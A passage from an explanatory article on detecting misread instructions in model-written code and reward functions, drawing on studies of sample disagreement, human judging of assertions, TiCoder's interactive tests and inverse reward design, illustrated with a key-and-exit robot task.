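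These tests still depend on one model's reading of the instruction. Having a different model write them helps only partly, because separate models often make the same mistakes. It is better to have a person who knows the task write the tests before seeing any code, but this takes longer.

### Comparing several readings

Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers, which can be read in two ways. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while another returns [1, 3, 4] because its writer thought that every copy of a repeated number should be removed. If a model writes several programs from the same instruction, differences in their outputs can reveal the ambiguity before anyone has decided which answer is right.

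Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measurement. A model's incoherence on a task, I, is the probability that two programs it writes independently give different outputs on a random input. Its error, E, is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so the probability of disagreement can't exceed the two programs' error probabilities added together:

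I ≤ 2·E

When each input has one correct output, any disagreement between the model's programs proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. If two programs disagree 30% of the time, their average error rate is at least 15%.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two collections of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per exercise and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the exercises with errors in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Ten programs from GPT-4o cost about two cents per MBPP exercise. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72% to 40% with two programs instead of ten, and rose to 81% with fifty.

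The method can't see an error that every sample shares. On MBPP exercises where all the programs agreed, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% overall. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. The blind spot was larger for some of the stronger models, as these MBPP results show:

| Model | Error | Incoherence | Exercises with errors that it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 30% | 94% |
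| Average of 16 models | 30% | 12% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 5% | 40% |

Claude 4 Sonnet was wrong nearly as often as the average model, but its programs tended to be wrong in the same way. Its detection rate on HumanEval was only 28%. Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous exercises where the reference solution follows a less obvious reading, the case that matters most for reward code.

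More samples help only if the model sometimes reads the instruction correctly. If it misreads an instruction 90% of the time, ten samples have a 65% chance of including at least one correct reading. If it misreads the instruction 99% of the time, that chance falls to about 10%. Raising the temperature, which makes the samples more varied, can also help. For GPT-4o on MBPP, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%.

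Reward functions need a different comparison, because two correct ones can return different numbers: one may return 1 for success and another 100. A tester should compare which of two runs each function scores higher, or which runs it counts as successes. The runs must include at least one that succeeds under one reading and fails under another. If every test run fetches the key, reward functions that require the key will agree with those that ignore it.

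### Demonstrations and outside measures of success

A demonstration does not depend on the wording of the instruction, because the person shows the task instead of describing it. Suppose someone steers the robot to the key and then to the exit. The code with the one-time bonus gives that run 0.2, but a search finds that going straight to the exit earns 0.5. Either the demonstrator chose a poor route or the reward code describes a different task, and the demonstrator can say which explanation is right.

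This requires time to perform the task and equipment to record it. A demonstration also doesn't show which of its features matter. A robot that fetches the key might be following an order or just taking an indirect route. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, has the same difficulty because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. On a map where the key lies on the direct path to the exit, a demonstration may look the same under both readings.

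A success measure from outside the text can also reveal a misreading, and it can do so across thousands of runs. For example, a sensor at the exit could record whether the person who wanted the key ended up with it. CARD used such a signal from its benchmark to rank successes above failures. Eureka's hand-written fitness functions could also have exposed the task descriptions that appeared to have "open" where the measure rewarded "close". However, someone has to choose and build the measure, and it is independent only if they don't derive it from the same instruction.

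### People as judges of assertions

Having a person approve model-written tests may not be enough. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers judge such tests. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and a model-written assertion about its result, and asked whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

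| Assertion | Judged accurately | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74% | about 4 out of 5 |
| Incorrect | 49% | about 4 out of 5 |

A reviewer with this record would approve about half of the wrong assertions and feel as sure about them as about the right ones. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall, and explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people more confident than no explanation did.

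In the hardest case, a function returned the distinct elements that two lists share, in order. The wrong assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it rejected the correct result for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Only 10% of participants shown this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those shown the correct version accepted it. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had usually worked through a specific input on which it failed, often to confirm a suspicion they already had.

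These participants compared an assertion with someone else's function. A task-setter judging a test of their own task knows the intention better, but still has to work out what the assertion permits. Specialists can miss this too. Lahiri describes a specification for the same shared-elements problem that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", even though it would have accepted a program that always returned an empty list. An automatic check found the problem by replacing the outputs of known examples with wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them.

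### Asking about one case at a time

TiCoder, a system that *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, supplies the concrete input and asks the user only for a verdict. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. If a programs pass a test and b fail it, the test's score is

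min(a, b) / max(a, b)

A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or undefined for that input. If the answer is right or wrong, TiCoder deletes the programs that contradict it and can ask again. In one of Lahiri's examples, the user asks for a program that finds the elements two lists share. When the user rejects a test that expects [2, 2] from [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], TiCoder deletes every program that keeps duplicates.

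*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports trying this with 15 programmers, nine of them from universities. For each of three small tasks, participants had to pick the correct program, if there was one, from up to five candidates.

| Help before seeing the programs | Correct choices | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45 |
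| Approve or reject two tests | 84% | 28 |
| Supply the expected output of two tests | 64% | 30 |

Approving tests significantly improved accuracy, while the gain from supplying outputs wasn't significant. The time per task did not differ significantly between the conditions. The trial was small, and the researchers had chosen tests that each caught one or two of the wrong programs, so the gain may be smaller when a model writes less useful tests. The participants worked from task descriptions given to them, so the study doesn't show how people judge cases from their own tasks.

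### One question for the key-and-exit task

Suppose a model writes two versions of the reward code from the instruction "bring the key to the exit". Reading A gives the one-time bonus for any arrival at the exit, and reading B gives it only if the robot is holding the key. A program can score a set of runs under both readings and choose the run whose two scores differ most. Here `total` takes the reward function as a second argument and clears the bonus record first.

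```python
def gap(run):
    difference = total(run, reading_a) - total(run, reading_b)
    return round(abs(difference), 6)

ask_about = max(RUNS, key=lambda run: (gap(run), -len(run)))
```

| Run | Reading A | Reading B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key, then exit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Juggle until time runs out | −4.8 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Drop the key just before leaving | 0.15 | −0.85 | 1.0 |
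| Walk straight out without the key | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Two runs tie, and the program picks the shorter one because it is easier to describe. The tester then asks the task-setter, "The robot walks straight to the exit and leaves the key behind. Has it done the task?" The task-setter says no, which rules out reading A. The tester also adds a permanent test that this run earns no exit reward.

The task-setter would have to read Python and notice a missing condition to find the same fault by reviewing the code. The question describes what happens without that condition, so anyone who knows what they wanted can answer it. They also don't have to check the bonus, the step cost or anything else on which the readings agree.

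Subtracting the returns works here because A and B use the same reward amounts. If two models chose different scales, the program should instead look for a pair of runs that the readings rank in opposite orders. Reading A gives a higher reward for walking out than for fetching the key, and B gives a lower one, so the question to ask is which of those two runs is better. With many readings, the program can use TiCoder's score to choose the run. If seven of ten reward functions reward walking out and three don't, that run scores 3/7, while a run scores 0 if all ten reward it.

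### When no reading is right, or the answer is wrong

The task-setter's answer can only select among the readings the model produced. Suppose the model never produced reading B and instead produced A and C, where C rewards the exit if the robot has picked up the key at any time. A and C still disagree about a robot that walks out without ever picking up the key, and the task-setter's "no" leaves C. But C also rewards a robot that fetches the key and drops it just before leaving. A and C both give that run 0.15, so a program that looks for disagreement will never select it for the task-setter to judge. A tester can guard against this by also asking about a few spoiled versions of the correct run, even if all the readings agree on them.

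Fakhoury and colleagues' larger experiment shows the same limit. They replaced the user with the reference solution, which always answers correctly, and let the system choose among 100 programs per exercise. With GPT-4-32k on MBPP, the top-ranked program was correct 82% of the time after one yes-or-no question, compared with 67% for a single program without questions. Four more questions raised this to only 84%. For 13% of the exercises, none of the 100 programs was correct, so no answer could have helped.

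A person can also misjudge the case. One task in the user study was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0, but half of the people who had to supply the output wrote 3. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught a proposed answer of 3. They recommend letting users skip a question because TiCoder deletes every correct program after a wrong verdict.

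Another method lowers the weight of a reading that conflicts with an answer instead of deleting the reading. If A and B start out equally likely and the task-setter answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, one answer that favours B makes it 90% likely. A second independent answer in favour of B raises that to about 99%. The second answer would add much less if both questions were about the same misunderstood word.

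### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to the reward code itself. It treats a written reward as evidence about the intended one, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Like He and Dragan's later search for revealing roads, the method assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in those situations.

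The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a designer who wants a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass. She tries her reward on maps with grass and dirt, and forgets that the robot may meet lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive through the lava. With the paper's method, the robot infers that a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so it can't rule that penalty out. It then chooses the path with the best worst case among the plausible rewards. In simulation, this robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. The same caution would make it avoid something unfamiliar but valuable.

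The method could help with the key-and-exit task if the writer had tried the code only on maps where the key lies on the way out. There, the robot would pick up the key for the bonus and carry it to the exit, so readings A and B would both fit the evidence. On the usual map, fetching the key earns 0.2 under either reading, while walking out earns 0.5 under A and −0.5 under B, so a robot that prepares for the worst case would fetch the key.

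But if the writer designed the code for the usual map, the method favours the wrong reading. It assumes that the writer wanted roughly the behaviour that scores best under the code, which is to walk out. Leaving aside a normalising constant, the evidence favours reading A over B by a factor of e^β, where β measures how reliable the designer is assumed to be. With β = 5, that is about 150 to 1. Inverse reward design suits a designer who understood the task but forgot a situation, whereas a misreading is a systematic error, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to future work. They also say that the method can't be expected to work well unless the rewards it considers include a reasonable approximation of the true one, and they propose asking the designer follow-up questions.

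*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops such questions. In its example, Alice designs a reward for a program that buys flights. The program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The method asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals the preference she left out.

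The method picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the true reward, allowing for mistakes by the person answering. Even with randomly chosen questions, small sets of candidate rewards led to better behaviour in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions actively improved the results further. However, all the answers came from a simulated designer. Mindermann and colleagues expect real people to struggle to compare two rewards that lead to very different kinds of mediocre behaviour, since each may be better in some respects, so they also tried questions that ask the designer to set only a few weights while the rest stay fixed. For the key-and-exit task, the tester can keep the comparison just as simple by offering two runs that differ only in whether the robot is holding the key when it leaves.
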